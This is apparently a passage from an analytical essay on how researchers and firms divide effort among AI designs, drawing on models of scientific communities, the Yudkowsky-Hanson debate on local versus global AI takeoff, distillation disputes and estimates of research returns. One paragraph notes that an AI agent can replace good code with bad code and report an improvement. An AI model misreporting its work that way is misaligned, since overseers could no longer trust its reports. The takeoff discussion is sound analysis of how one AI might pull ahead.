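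Conant's reasoning resembles Nelson's, applied to a case where delay could do enormous harm, but the programme went further than Nelson later advised. It kept several methods going well past the cheap early stage and built full-size plants for them before anyone knew which would work. It dropped only the centrifuge, which Conant called the "weakest horse" in October 1942. Less than a year earlier, according to Scherer, the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion had seemed the two best options.

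Gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a porous barrier, also ran into trouble because engineers struggled to make a barrier that worked. According to the US Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*, the army had expected the diffusion plant to supply most of the uranium-235, but in summer 1943 it cut the plant back to preparing material for the electromagnetic plant. Both plants remained in doubt well into 1944, so the army added a third method, liquid thermal diffusion, as a backup. It took all three methods to produce enough uranium for one bomb.

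If a planner had backed only the two methods favoured in December 1941, one would have failed and the other would have fallen behind schedule, though extra engineers might have solved its barrier problem sooner. The uranium methods were also worth more together than the designs in the ten-team example, where one success makes the others unnecessary. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site of the uranium plants, partly enriched material from one process could be fed into another. AI designs would offer the same benefit only if their parts worked together.

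The plutonium route supplied the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In autumn 1942 Conant was particularly doubtful about it, partly because nobody had yet made a visible quantity of the element.

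## Do researchers left to themselves spread out enough?

Conant could keep four routes to a bomb open because one programme paid for all of them. Nobody has that authority over AI research, where scientists choose what to work on and companies choose what to fund. If each picks the design that looks most likely to work, they may all pick the same one.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) modeled this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* by imagining chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. They all agree that X-rays give the better chance, so they all use X-rays, and if only toy models would have worked, they never find the structure.

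Kitcher gave each method a return function, which other writers call a success function. It gives the chance that the method succeeds when n people work on it. One of the forms he considered is

s(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff, k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people, and e is about 2.718. To keep the algebra simple, he assumed that at most one of the two methods can work.

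Suppose 500 AI researchers can choose between design A, with p = 50%, and design B, with p = 30%, and k is 0.01 for both. A hundred researchers would then realise about 63% of a design's potential, and 300 would realise 95%.

| How researchers choose | On design A | On design B | Chance that one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins the likelier design | 500 | 0 | 50% |
| Everyone seeks the best chance of a prize | 332 | 168 | 73% |
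| A planner divides them | 276 | 224 | 74% |

In Kitcher's model, the best number of people to assign to design A is N/2 + ln(p_A/p_B)/2k, where N is the total staff and ln is the natural logarithm. Here that is 250 + 26 = 276. Design B gets the other 45% of the staff, although it is clearly less promising, because A already has so many people that one more would add almost nothing.

The middle row shows Kitcher's surprising result that ambitious scientists can do better for their field than scientists who only want to follow the best method. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone working on the successful design is equally likely to be the discoverer. If all 500 people are on A, each has a 0.1% chance of winning. Someone who moves to B alone has a 0.3% chance, so people keep moving until nobody would gain by switching. By then the community is almost as well off as it would be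 under a planner.

This works only if the first person to leave can achieve something alone. Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. If each design needs 100 people to reach its full potential, his formula for this case cuts a lone defector's chance of the prize to about 0.009%, so everyone stays on A. But if 13 people move together, each of them has a better chance than before. Kitcher concluded that laboratory heads who bring their whole group when they change direction can help a field. An AI company can reassign a team in the same way, but an engineer with a new architecture and no computing budget can't bring a group along.

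### Credit for being first

Science has long given most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) argued that this priority rule is well suited to research in which a second success brings society little extra benefit. He compared it with other schemes, including one he called Marge, in which researchers earn credit according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. In the two-design example, Marge would produce exactly the planner's division, since people would move until one more person added as much to A's chance of success as to B's. If both designs could work, though, Marge would also reward a second success that society hardly needs, while the priority rule gives no credit for coming second.

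Researchers can respond to these incentives only if they know what everyone else is doing. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tested this with 500 simulated scientists who earned credit under the Marge rule. They chose between two projects with the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach that maximum. When all the scientists could see one another's choices, most joined the harder project, which was the right division for a community of that size. When each could see only about 37% of the others, most chose the easier project, and at about 13%, nobody chose the harder one. A scientist who sees few colleagues behaves as if the community were small, and in a small community everyone should work on the easier project.

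AI researchers have some of this information. They all know that the leading companies build on the Transformer, but they can't easily tell how many people inside those companies are working on alternatives.

The reward for coming first is also smaller than the models assume. Stein (2021) studied races in structural biology, where a public databank of protein structures can be used to identify teams working on the same discovery. Teams that lost the race were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and they received 20% fewer citations. Because losing teams keep most of the credit, researchers have less reason to avoid a crowded topic than Kitcher's prize-seekers do.

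Strevens later considered, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), several ways his own account could fail and one research programme could attract far too many people. If researchers start with a bias towards a programme, crowding puts some newcomers off but only reduces the excess. In *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), Romero objects that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments. Kitcher had assumed that everyone can tell at once whether an answer is correct. Without that assumption, the rule may reward a team for a result that doesn't hold up and draw others into its approach.

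### Firms that share a market

Companies face a similar choice, with revenue in place of credit. Suppose ten firms each pick one of two research directions. Success in direction A opens a market worth $100 billion, and success in B opens one worth $40 billion. Each firm has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others, and the successful firms in a direction split its market equally.

The total expected value is highest, at $135.9 billion, with six firms in A and four in B. But the firms won't stay there, because one that moves from B to A can expect $14.2 billion in revenue instead of $9.4 billion. Almost all of that $14.2 billion would otherwise go to the six firms already in A, since a seventh raises A's expected value by only $0.8 billion. The firms settle at eight in A and two in B, and the total falls to $129.6 billion. That is only 5% lower, but the chance that anyone succeeds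 in B drops from 94% to 75%.

Competition therefore spreads the firms out, but not far enough, just as Kitcher's prize-seekers put 332 people on A when 276 would have been best. A subsidy could correct this by raising the reward for B from $40 billion to $65 billion, since the firms would then choose the six-four split themselves. Kleinberg and Oren similarly show, in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, that a scientific community can become more productive when some research questions earn more credit than they seem to deserve.

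### How bad luck can end a search

In all these models, researchers know each design's chances from the start. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when they have to learn those chances by trying the designs. He used a bandit problem, named after slot machines, whose odds a gambler can learn only by playing. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the version he published in 2007.

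1. Researchers choose between option A, which they know succeeds 50% of the time, and option B, which succeeds either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. In fact B is the better option, at 50.1%.
2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. Those above one half work on B and the rest work on A.
3. In every round, each researcher tries the chosen option 1,000 times and shares the results with the colleagues in their network.
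4. Everyone revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and chooses again.

With a difference this small, about 46% of the batches from B make it look worse than A. About one batch in ten has 480 successes or fewer, which is enough to lower a researcher's belief from 0.53 to 0.49. A researcher whose belief falls below one half switches to A. If ten researchers share everything, such a batch lowers all ten beliefs at once. Once everyone is below one half, nobody tests B any more, and further tests of A can't change those beliefs because everyone already knows how often A succeeds.

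If the researchers instead form a ring and share results only with their two neighbours, most of them never see the bad batch. They go on testing B and can later persuade the others to return to it. Zollman found that such sparse networks learned more slowly than fully connected ones but settled on the better option more often.

Premature convergence happens when a community settles on one option before the alternatives have had a fair test. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives the history of stomach ulcers as an example. For decades some doctors blamed excess acid and others bacteria. In 1954 an influential study seemed to rule bacteria out, and research on them almost stopped. Thirty years later Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were the cause.

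Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that sharing less helps only when the problem is very hard. They compared a fully connected group with a ring, in which each researcher sees only two neighbors' results. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Most of the advantage also disappeared in larger communities. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original 50.1%, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20. Smaller batches of data made the advantage bigger. The ring was slower in these runs but never less accurate.

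Even for hard problems, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than withholding results. Some researchers can be stubborn or keep testing the option that looks worse, and the community can demand more data before it drops an option. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers who often tried the less favoured option did better when they shared all their results. Similarly, in *The Mix Matters*, moving towards colleagues' opinions during a disagreement harms inquiry only if researchers concentrate on whichever hypothesis seems most likely.

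Every version of these models supports transient diversity, in which a community pursues several options for a while and then agrees on one. But diversity can last too long. Zollman found that researchers who were both stubborn and poorly connected could go on disagreeing until the simulation ended. Wu and O'Connor (2022) also warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that create diversity can delay agreement on a theory that works.

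It is hard to say whether AI research falls inside the narrow range where sharing less would help. Only a few organisations can afford the largest training runs, so in that respect the field resembles a small community with little data. But the gap between a good design and a bad one may be far larger than a tenth of a percentage point. The ulcer case also suggests a danger that Zollman's model leaves out. The 1954 study examined more than 1,000 patients, but it used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, and thousands more samples with the same stain would have given the same wrong answer. Similarly, if an AI design works only on a large scale, repeating a small trial of it would not show that it works.

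### Do diverse groups beat the best individuals?

Zollman's researchers differ only in what they believe. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page studied solvers who differ in how they search. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, they placed possible solutions around a circle and gave each a random value. Each solver has a rule for which solutions ahead to check, such as those three and seven steps away. The group searches from the best solution found so far and stops when no member can improve on it. Hong and Page found that diverse teams of middling solvers could beat teams of the best individual solvers.

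This happens because the best solvers tend to use similar rules and so get stuck in the same places. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* adds that the effect requires a rugged terrain, with many solutions that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall, and many possible rules for solvers to choose from.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they summarised as "diversity trumps ability". *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how it works. The four solutions are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the table gives the solution each solver reaches from each starting point.

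| Start | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.5) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1) | d | d | d |

If all four starts are equally likely, solver 1 is the best individual, with an average result of 0.75. The others average 0.69. Two copies of solver 1 still average 0.75, because both stop at b. Solvers 2 and 3 together average 0.81, so two weaker but different solvers beat two copies of the best one. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach the top. But adding solver 3 to solver 1 doesn't improve the result, even though they are different, because solver 3 can't move from any point where solver 1 is stuck.

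Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that Hong and Page's case was fundamentally flawed, and Romaniega develops the criticism by listing what the theorem assumes. It assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, that every solver fails from some starting point, and that someone in the population can improve any solution short of the best. It also assumes an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver, and that one type is the best on average. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, because a large random group will contain every type and must reach the best solution, while the group of top performers consists of copies of a single solver that sometimes fails.

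Romaniega changes the assumptions of Hong and Page's theorem, removing copies of the same problem solver among other things, and proves a theorem in which ability beats diversity. This criticism badly weakens Hong and Page's theorem as evidence about people, since a panel of top experts isn't made up of clones. Romaniega acknowledges that it doesn't show diversity is useless. A new member helps a group by making progress where the others are stuck, and being different doesn't guarantee that.

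### Teams of AI agents

Singer and Garzino Demo, philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, apply this literature to AI. They want developers to build communities of different models that work together instead of aiming for one superintelligent model. They expect such communities to search more widely, be less likely to converge too early, and divide labour between cautious and speculative agents. They also argue that AI teams avoid much of the friction that makes diverse human teams hard to run. Their case rests on models of human groups and episodes from the history of science, not on experiments with AI agents.

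Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make agents differ. Developers can make copies of one model choose words more randomly. They can give the copies different instructions, asking one to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. Or they can use models with different training data or architectures. Singer and Garzino Demo consider only the last a deep difference. When a model criticises its own answer, the gaps in its training that affected the answer usually affect the criticism too. They make a similar objection to "mixture of experts" models, which send different inputs to different parts of one network, because developers train all the parts together towards one goal.

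Copies of one model do a growing share of AI research, so it matters which results about human communities also apply to them. Kitcher's incentive problem mostly disappears, because a company that runs 500 copies can assign 276 to one design and 224 to another without offering prizes. If it instead tells every copy to pursue the most promising design, they are likely to choose the same one.

Zollman's remedy, a sparse network, works poorly for identical copies because it preserves existing differences of opinion, and the copies may have none. Ten researchers with independent random beliefs all start out favouring the worse option about once in 1,000 times, while ten copies that share one random belief do so half the time. When that happens, none of the copies ever tests the better option, however little they communicate, unless a developer orders some of them to.

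Hong and Page's theorem is a poor guide to human experts because of its assumption about clones, but that assumption fits copies of an AI model much better. The fit isn't exact, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model proposes the idea that would solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A hundred copies making one attempt each then have about a 10% chance of finding it. A different model that proposes it once in 20 attempts has about the same chance after two attempts. If the first model never proposes the idea because of a gap in its training, more copies won't help.

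Hong and Page's theorem also assumes that solvers never make a solution worse. This assumption is harder to meet, because an AI agent can replace good code with bad code and report an improvement. A team of different models can safely build on one another's work only if it has a reliable way to reject such changes. Software tests can sometimes do this for code, but a proposed AI design is much harder to check.

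## Would improvements stay inside one system or spread to its rivals?

In most models of scientific communities, anyone can adopt a better option once somebody has found it and shared the result. This may not be true of self-improving AI. If its improvements spread, many designs and projects can advance together, and a team that backed the wrong design can adopt what worked elsewhere. But in a local takeoff, an intelligence explosion whose gains stay inside one system or project, the first system to improve itself quickly may leave the others behind.

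Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to "go FOOM", his phrase for becoming, within weeks or hours, far more capable than anything else in existence. Hanson expected improvements to spread through an economy of AIs.

### How feedback changes growth

Yudkowsky's case starts with an investor who owns a bond and spends the interest every year. Yudkowsky, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, wrote the total interest received as

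y = m·t,

where t is time and m is the yearly payment. If the investor uses each payment to buy more bonds, the speed of growth depends on how much has already built up:

dy/dt = m·y.

Here y is now the total invested, dy/dt is the speed at which it grows, and m is the interest rate. The solution is that y grows exponentially. An investor who puts in $100,000 at 5% and spends the interest receives $250,000 over 50 years and still has the original $100,000. An investor who reinvests the interest has about $1.15 million after the same period.

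A single improvement doesn't have this effect. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run, speeds itself up only once by optimising its own code. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed testing for strong recursion by adding to what has been achieved so far and seeing whether progress gets much faster. He guessed that if engineers at the chip maker Intel got computers from ten years in the future, the time they took to double computing power would fall only from about 18 months to 17, because their computers weren't what held them back.

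Now suppose the engineers are software running on the chips they design. The first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 9 months and the third takes 4.5. At that rate, an endless series of doublings would fit into 36 months. Giving these engineers chips 64 times as fast would make progress 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, and he noted that physical limits would stop the process before it reached infinity.

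AI research in 2026 falls between the two cases. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, which is a far larger effect than Yudkowsky expected from giving engineers better computers. But people still make many of the decisions, and they don't think faster when the models improve.

Yudkowsky's equations don't support his conclusion that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up" and that smooth growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He took the curve that progress follows under constant effort and replaced time with the progress made so far. The table applies this method to three curves. In the last column, two projects share nothing, and the leader starts with 1.1 times its rival's ability.

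| Progress by time t under constant effort | Speed with feedback | Growth from a start of 1 | Leader's ability relative to its rival's at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √t | √y | (1 + t/2)² | 1.07 times |
| t | y | e^t | 1.10 times |
| t² | y² | 1/(1 − t), infinite at t = 1 | 11 times |

In the first row, growth neither stops nor explodes, and the same is true for any power of t between 0 and 1. So smooth growth is possible over a wide range of diminishing returns. The returns also matter to rivals. As the last column shows, a small lead shrinks in the first row and becomes overwhelming in the third, even though no improvements spread in either case.

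Yudkowsky had a separate reason for expecting strong returns. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains but can do vastly more, so he thought evolution had not hit diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson replied that the size difference was far from enough to show this. He also objected that Yudkowsky's equations left out things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include.

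### The argument over sharing

Strong feedback alone doesn't make a takeoff local, because the gains might feed back through a whole industry. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that differences between designs would prevent this:

1. AI programs of the time shared raw data, such as records of chess games, but not what they had learned from it. It was easier for each new program to redo the learning.
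2. Even two copies of one program that separately learned about apples would store the idea in forms the other couldn't read. AIs with different designs would have a much harder time.
3. Changes to code face the same barrier, since an AI can modify its own code more easily than it can sell the change to an AI written differently.
4. AIs that understood the general idea behind an improvement could adapt it to their own code. But they would then be able to do AI research, and Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to have started by that point.

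He allowed an exception for AIs that shared a design and were built to trade what they learned. He also doubted that many specialised AIs could together do everything people do if none of them was generally capable. That would be like an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

Three days later, in *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in many forms and then settle on one. Early cars, for example, ran on steam as well as petrol. He attributed the incompatible designs Yudkowsky had seen at AGI conferences to visionaries, and said commercial software makers try much harder to match standards. He also thought a good architecture would achieve little without vast accumulated knowledge, and cited Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, as an attempt to supply it. He concluded that groups that shared enough standards to build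 on one another's work would beat loners who started from scratch.

Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with two comparisons. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries already had. But as the ancestors of humans evolved better brains, chimpanzees fell further behind, because genes didn't pass between the two. He then described two extreme kinds of takeoff:

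| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to share much | Similar enough to trade knowledge and code |
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Research results | Mostly secret | Mostly published or sold |
| Where an AI's improvements come from | Its own changes to itself | Other AIs and outside researchers |
| Leads | A late jump turns a lead of days into a gulf | Leads stay small because laggards catch up |

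He still expected an outcome closer to the local extreme, mainly because he thought the returns on self-improvement would be very large. But Hanson's argument had moved him "significantly" towards thinking the global version was possible, as had the fact that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms.

Both men accepted that gains spread more easily between similar designs. This is a problem for anyone who wants many different designs so that no single AI can pull ahead, because projects with incompatible designs may each have to improve alone instead of copying one another's improvements.

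### What happened to designs

Hanson was right about convergence. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scored the two men's predictions about 15 years after the debate began, AI settled on neural networks, and to a very great degree on the Transformer. An improvement to the Transformer can therefore help with speech, text and images. Developers also reuse what one network has learned in another. They can adapt a language model to handle images, and can sometimes combine two image generators that began as the same model by averaging their numerical settings. Yudkowsky had made an exception for AIs built alike, which covers this averaging, but it takes much less work than he expected.

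Methods spread between projects through publications and job moves. OpenAI built its first GPT model on Google's Transformer in 2018. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Llion Jones, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google and co-founded Sakana AI. In all these cases people transferred the methods, whereas the 2008 debate was largely about what AIs would trade among themselves.

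Hanson also comes out ahead on computing power in the same scoring. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 1996 desktop computer might be able to run a mind about as capable as a human's. But progress after 2012 relied on far more computing power, and the amount used in training runs doubled about every six months until 2020. That reliance makes a local takeoff harder, because an AI can rewrite its code much faster than it can obtain new chips.

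Yudkowsky did better on two other predictions. He dismissed Cyc, which later AI systems did not need. He also thought AI would arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer, while Hanson leaned slightly the other way. Yudkowsky was also right that the strongest AIs would be generalists. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave the same six models 11 tasks from its own work, which included designing graphics, writing code and planning research.

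### Training on a rival's answers

Neither man predicted how easily one AI could learn from another's output. In distillation, developers train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a widely used and legitimate method, which AI companies apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also use it to acquire abilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop.

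Distillation works between models of different designs because the weaker model needs only the text of the stronger model's answers. Yudkowsky thought that AIs would find it easier to take in data and redo the learning than to import each other's knowledge directly. Distillation works this way, but he took it as a reason gains would stay local. He didn't allow for data that consisted of a rival's finished reasoning, and a model trained on that data can gain much of the rival's progress.

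In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September, Anthropic had counted almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and linked 151 million of them to Alibaba (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot later that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

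The American government went further in a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies named six companies and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but both came out months after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, though they don't say so.

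In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that distillation is common across the industry. He calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and stop China from advancing. Both sides have a commercial or national interest in the dispute.

Even if every accusation is true, we can tell little from the number of exchanges about how much distillation improved the Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the American disclosures don't measure this. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while training a large model from scratch takes trillions. But a model may learn far more per token from a strong model's worked answers than from ordinary web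 pages. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results.

Rivals can also use a leading model as a research tool. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and analyse its own software. When a company sells access to an AI that speeds up research, anyone who can get an account gains part of that speed-up.

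### How far behind are the followers?

The leading companies are close together. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the results for October:

| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 166 |
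| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that an eight-point gap on this index corresponds to about four months of progress. At that rate, Google was about six weeks behind the other two.

Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, show how quickly companies outside this group catch up. For each model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public.

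| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

These releases run from 2024 to December 2026 and show no clear trend. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because it was still the best open-weight model.

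Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla puts open models about 4.4 months behind on the length of task they can complete. Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. When Epoch tried open-weight models on its own work, they struggled even with well-defined tasks, so test scores may understate how far behind they are in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, and think the best open models can now do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's business grow. They also warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of tests, because every test reflects the period when it was written.

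A short lag doesn't prove that improvements spread, because a follower might make the same discoveries independently or buy enough chips to make up for worse methods. Whatever the cause, no company has yet turned a lead into the runaway advantage that Yudkowsky feared. On this evidence, Hanson's account fits the period up to 2026 much better.

### Would a three-month lag be short enough?

A lag that is harmless at one speed can be decisive at another. Suppose a rival always stays three months behind the leader.

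| Time for the leader's ability to double | Leader's ability relative to its rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

METR's measure of task length doubles about every 3.6 months, which puts the field close to the second row of the table now. In an intelligence explosion the field would move down the table, and if the lag stayed at three months, it could become the gulf Yudkowsky described. But if rivals also have AI that copies improvements faster, the lag might shrink as quickly as the leader's progress speeds up, and the ratio would stay near two. No one has been able to test this, because no AI yet improves itself without people.

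The lag might also grow, since companies can choose to share less. OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023, and much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's research speed remains redacted. None of the 16 notable open-weight releases that Mozilla examined came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. To counter distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect that a customer is using them to train a rival model.

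A company could prevent distillation much more completely by keeping its best model for its own research. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If they hold each model back for two months, a rival three months behind the public models is five months behind the private ones. If ability doubled every month, the leader would be 32 times as capable as the rival instead of 8 times.

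For now, AI companies have a strong reason to sell access to their models, because they need revenue to pay for chips and staff. In 2013, Yudkowsky made a similar point about the novelist Stephen King, who earns far more by selling a novel to many readers than by keeping it. But Yudkowsky thought the owner of a discovery would have reason to keep it private if it was powerful enough and they could exploit it before anyone else found it. An AI company would face that choice if using its model for research became more valuable than selling access to it.

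A takeoff could also begin with a design that the leading companies don't use. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that language models will never reach superhuman intelligence and that a design closer to the human brain eventually will. It estimates that such a design would need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to go from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman, and that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level version. A small team could then finish the work before anyone else knew the design worked, even without recursive self-improvement. Hanson's success in predicting convergence offers little reassurance in this case, because improvements might not transfer between the Transformer and the new design.

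The main evidence for this view is that a single brain design has allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets. This shows that a very general way of learning exists, but not how hard it would be to find or how much computing power it would need. *Foom & Doom 1* explains why nobody has found it yet by comparing it with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was then unsolved despite a $1 million prize. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the hypothesis. This makes the essay's prediction that existing AI will be only a helpful tool in finding the new design less plausible. If AI does much of the searching, the companies with the strongest models are more likely to find it first, and those companies are only weeks apart.

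## How much faster would one pooled project be?

The leading AI companies are only weeks apart in progress and build on the same architecture, so merging them would reduce the number of projects but not the number of designs. The merged project would have more researchers and chips than any company has now. How much faster it would go depends largely on λ, for which the evidence is poor.

### How effort turns into progress

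Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones, an American economist, proposed in 1995. In one common form it is

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · E^λ · A^(−β).

A is the level of the technology, the left-hand side is its growth rate, E is research effort, and θ is a constant. For AI software, A usually measures efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computing power, A has doubled.

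In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) attributes a λ below 1 to the "stepping-on-toes effect", economists' name for duplicated work and time lost to coordination. Ord attributes a positive β to the "fishing-out effect", in which ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. With β = 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce.

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If effort grows steadily, A eventually doubles r times for each doubling of effort.

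A merger raises E but doesn't change β or r. Suppose two projects each keep their effort constant and one has four times as much as the other. The larger project reaches any given level 4^λ times as quickly, whatever the value of β, because both projects have to find equally hard ideas to get there.

### Estimates of λ

Researchers have struggled to measure λ. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried several statistical methods on the American economy, computer chess and other software. Often, no measure of effort explained progress significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that effort made no difference. One difficulty is deciding whose effort to count. A chess program's progress might depend on its own developers or on everyone who writes game-playing programs, and the two groups can grow at very different rates.

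For research in general, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many earlier estimates. Erdil and colleagues describe the result as "fairly strong diminishing returns". For AI, Davidson and Houlden used λ = 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They said they knew of no good evidence for any value.

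*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure, λ = 1.40. This is the average of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. Taken literally, it would make four merged labs seven times as fast as one. But computing power grew rapidly over the period studied, so some of the gains attributed to extra researchers may have come from extra chips.

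AI researchers' guesses imply a λ closer to 0.6. Davidson and Houlden report interviews in which researchers thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40%. In a separate survey, five researchers considered replacing every human researcher with 30 AI copies that each think 30 times as fast. Their answers imply that this 900-fold increase in labour would make software progress about ten times as fast. If both relationships are power laws, the exponents are about 0.22 for computing power and 0.34 for labour. A merger increases both inputs, so λ would be the sum of the exponents, 0.56. That is probably a little high, because a merger adds researchers who work in parallel, which helps less than making each researcher think faster.

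λ may also fall as a project grows. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing. At any given time, then, there is a limit to how much effort a project can use. Better tools for dividing up the work raise the limit, but someone has to develop them. This matters more for a company with a million AI researchers than for a merger of four labs.

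### Can software improve itself without more chips?

The same equation gives a condition for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Davidson and Houlden show that progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. A merger doesn't change r, so it can't cause an explosion that wouldn't otherwise happen, though it could make either the explosion or the slowdown happen sooner.

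Davidson and Houlden put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from data on computer vision and made five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after its main training run | 4.0 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3.0 |
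| Researchers would have no larger machines to exploit | 1.7 |
| The remaining improvements would be harder to find | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out, and some of those adjustments are guesses. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for the three research areas, but the whole 90% range is above 1 only for language models.

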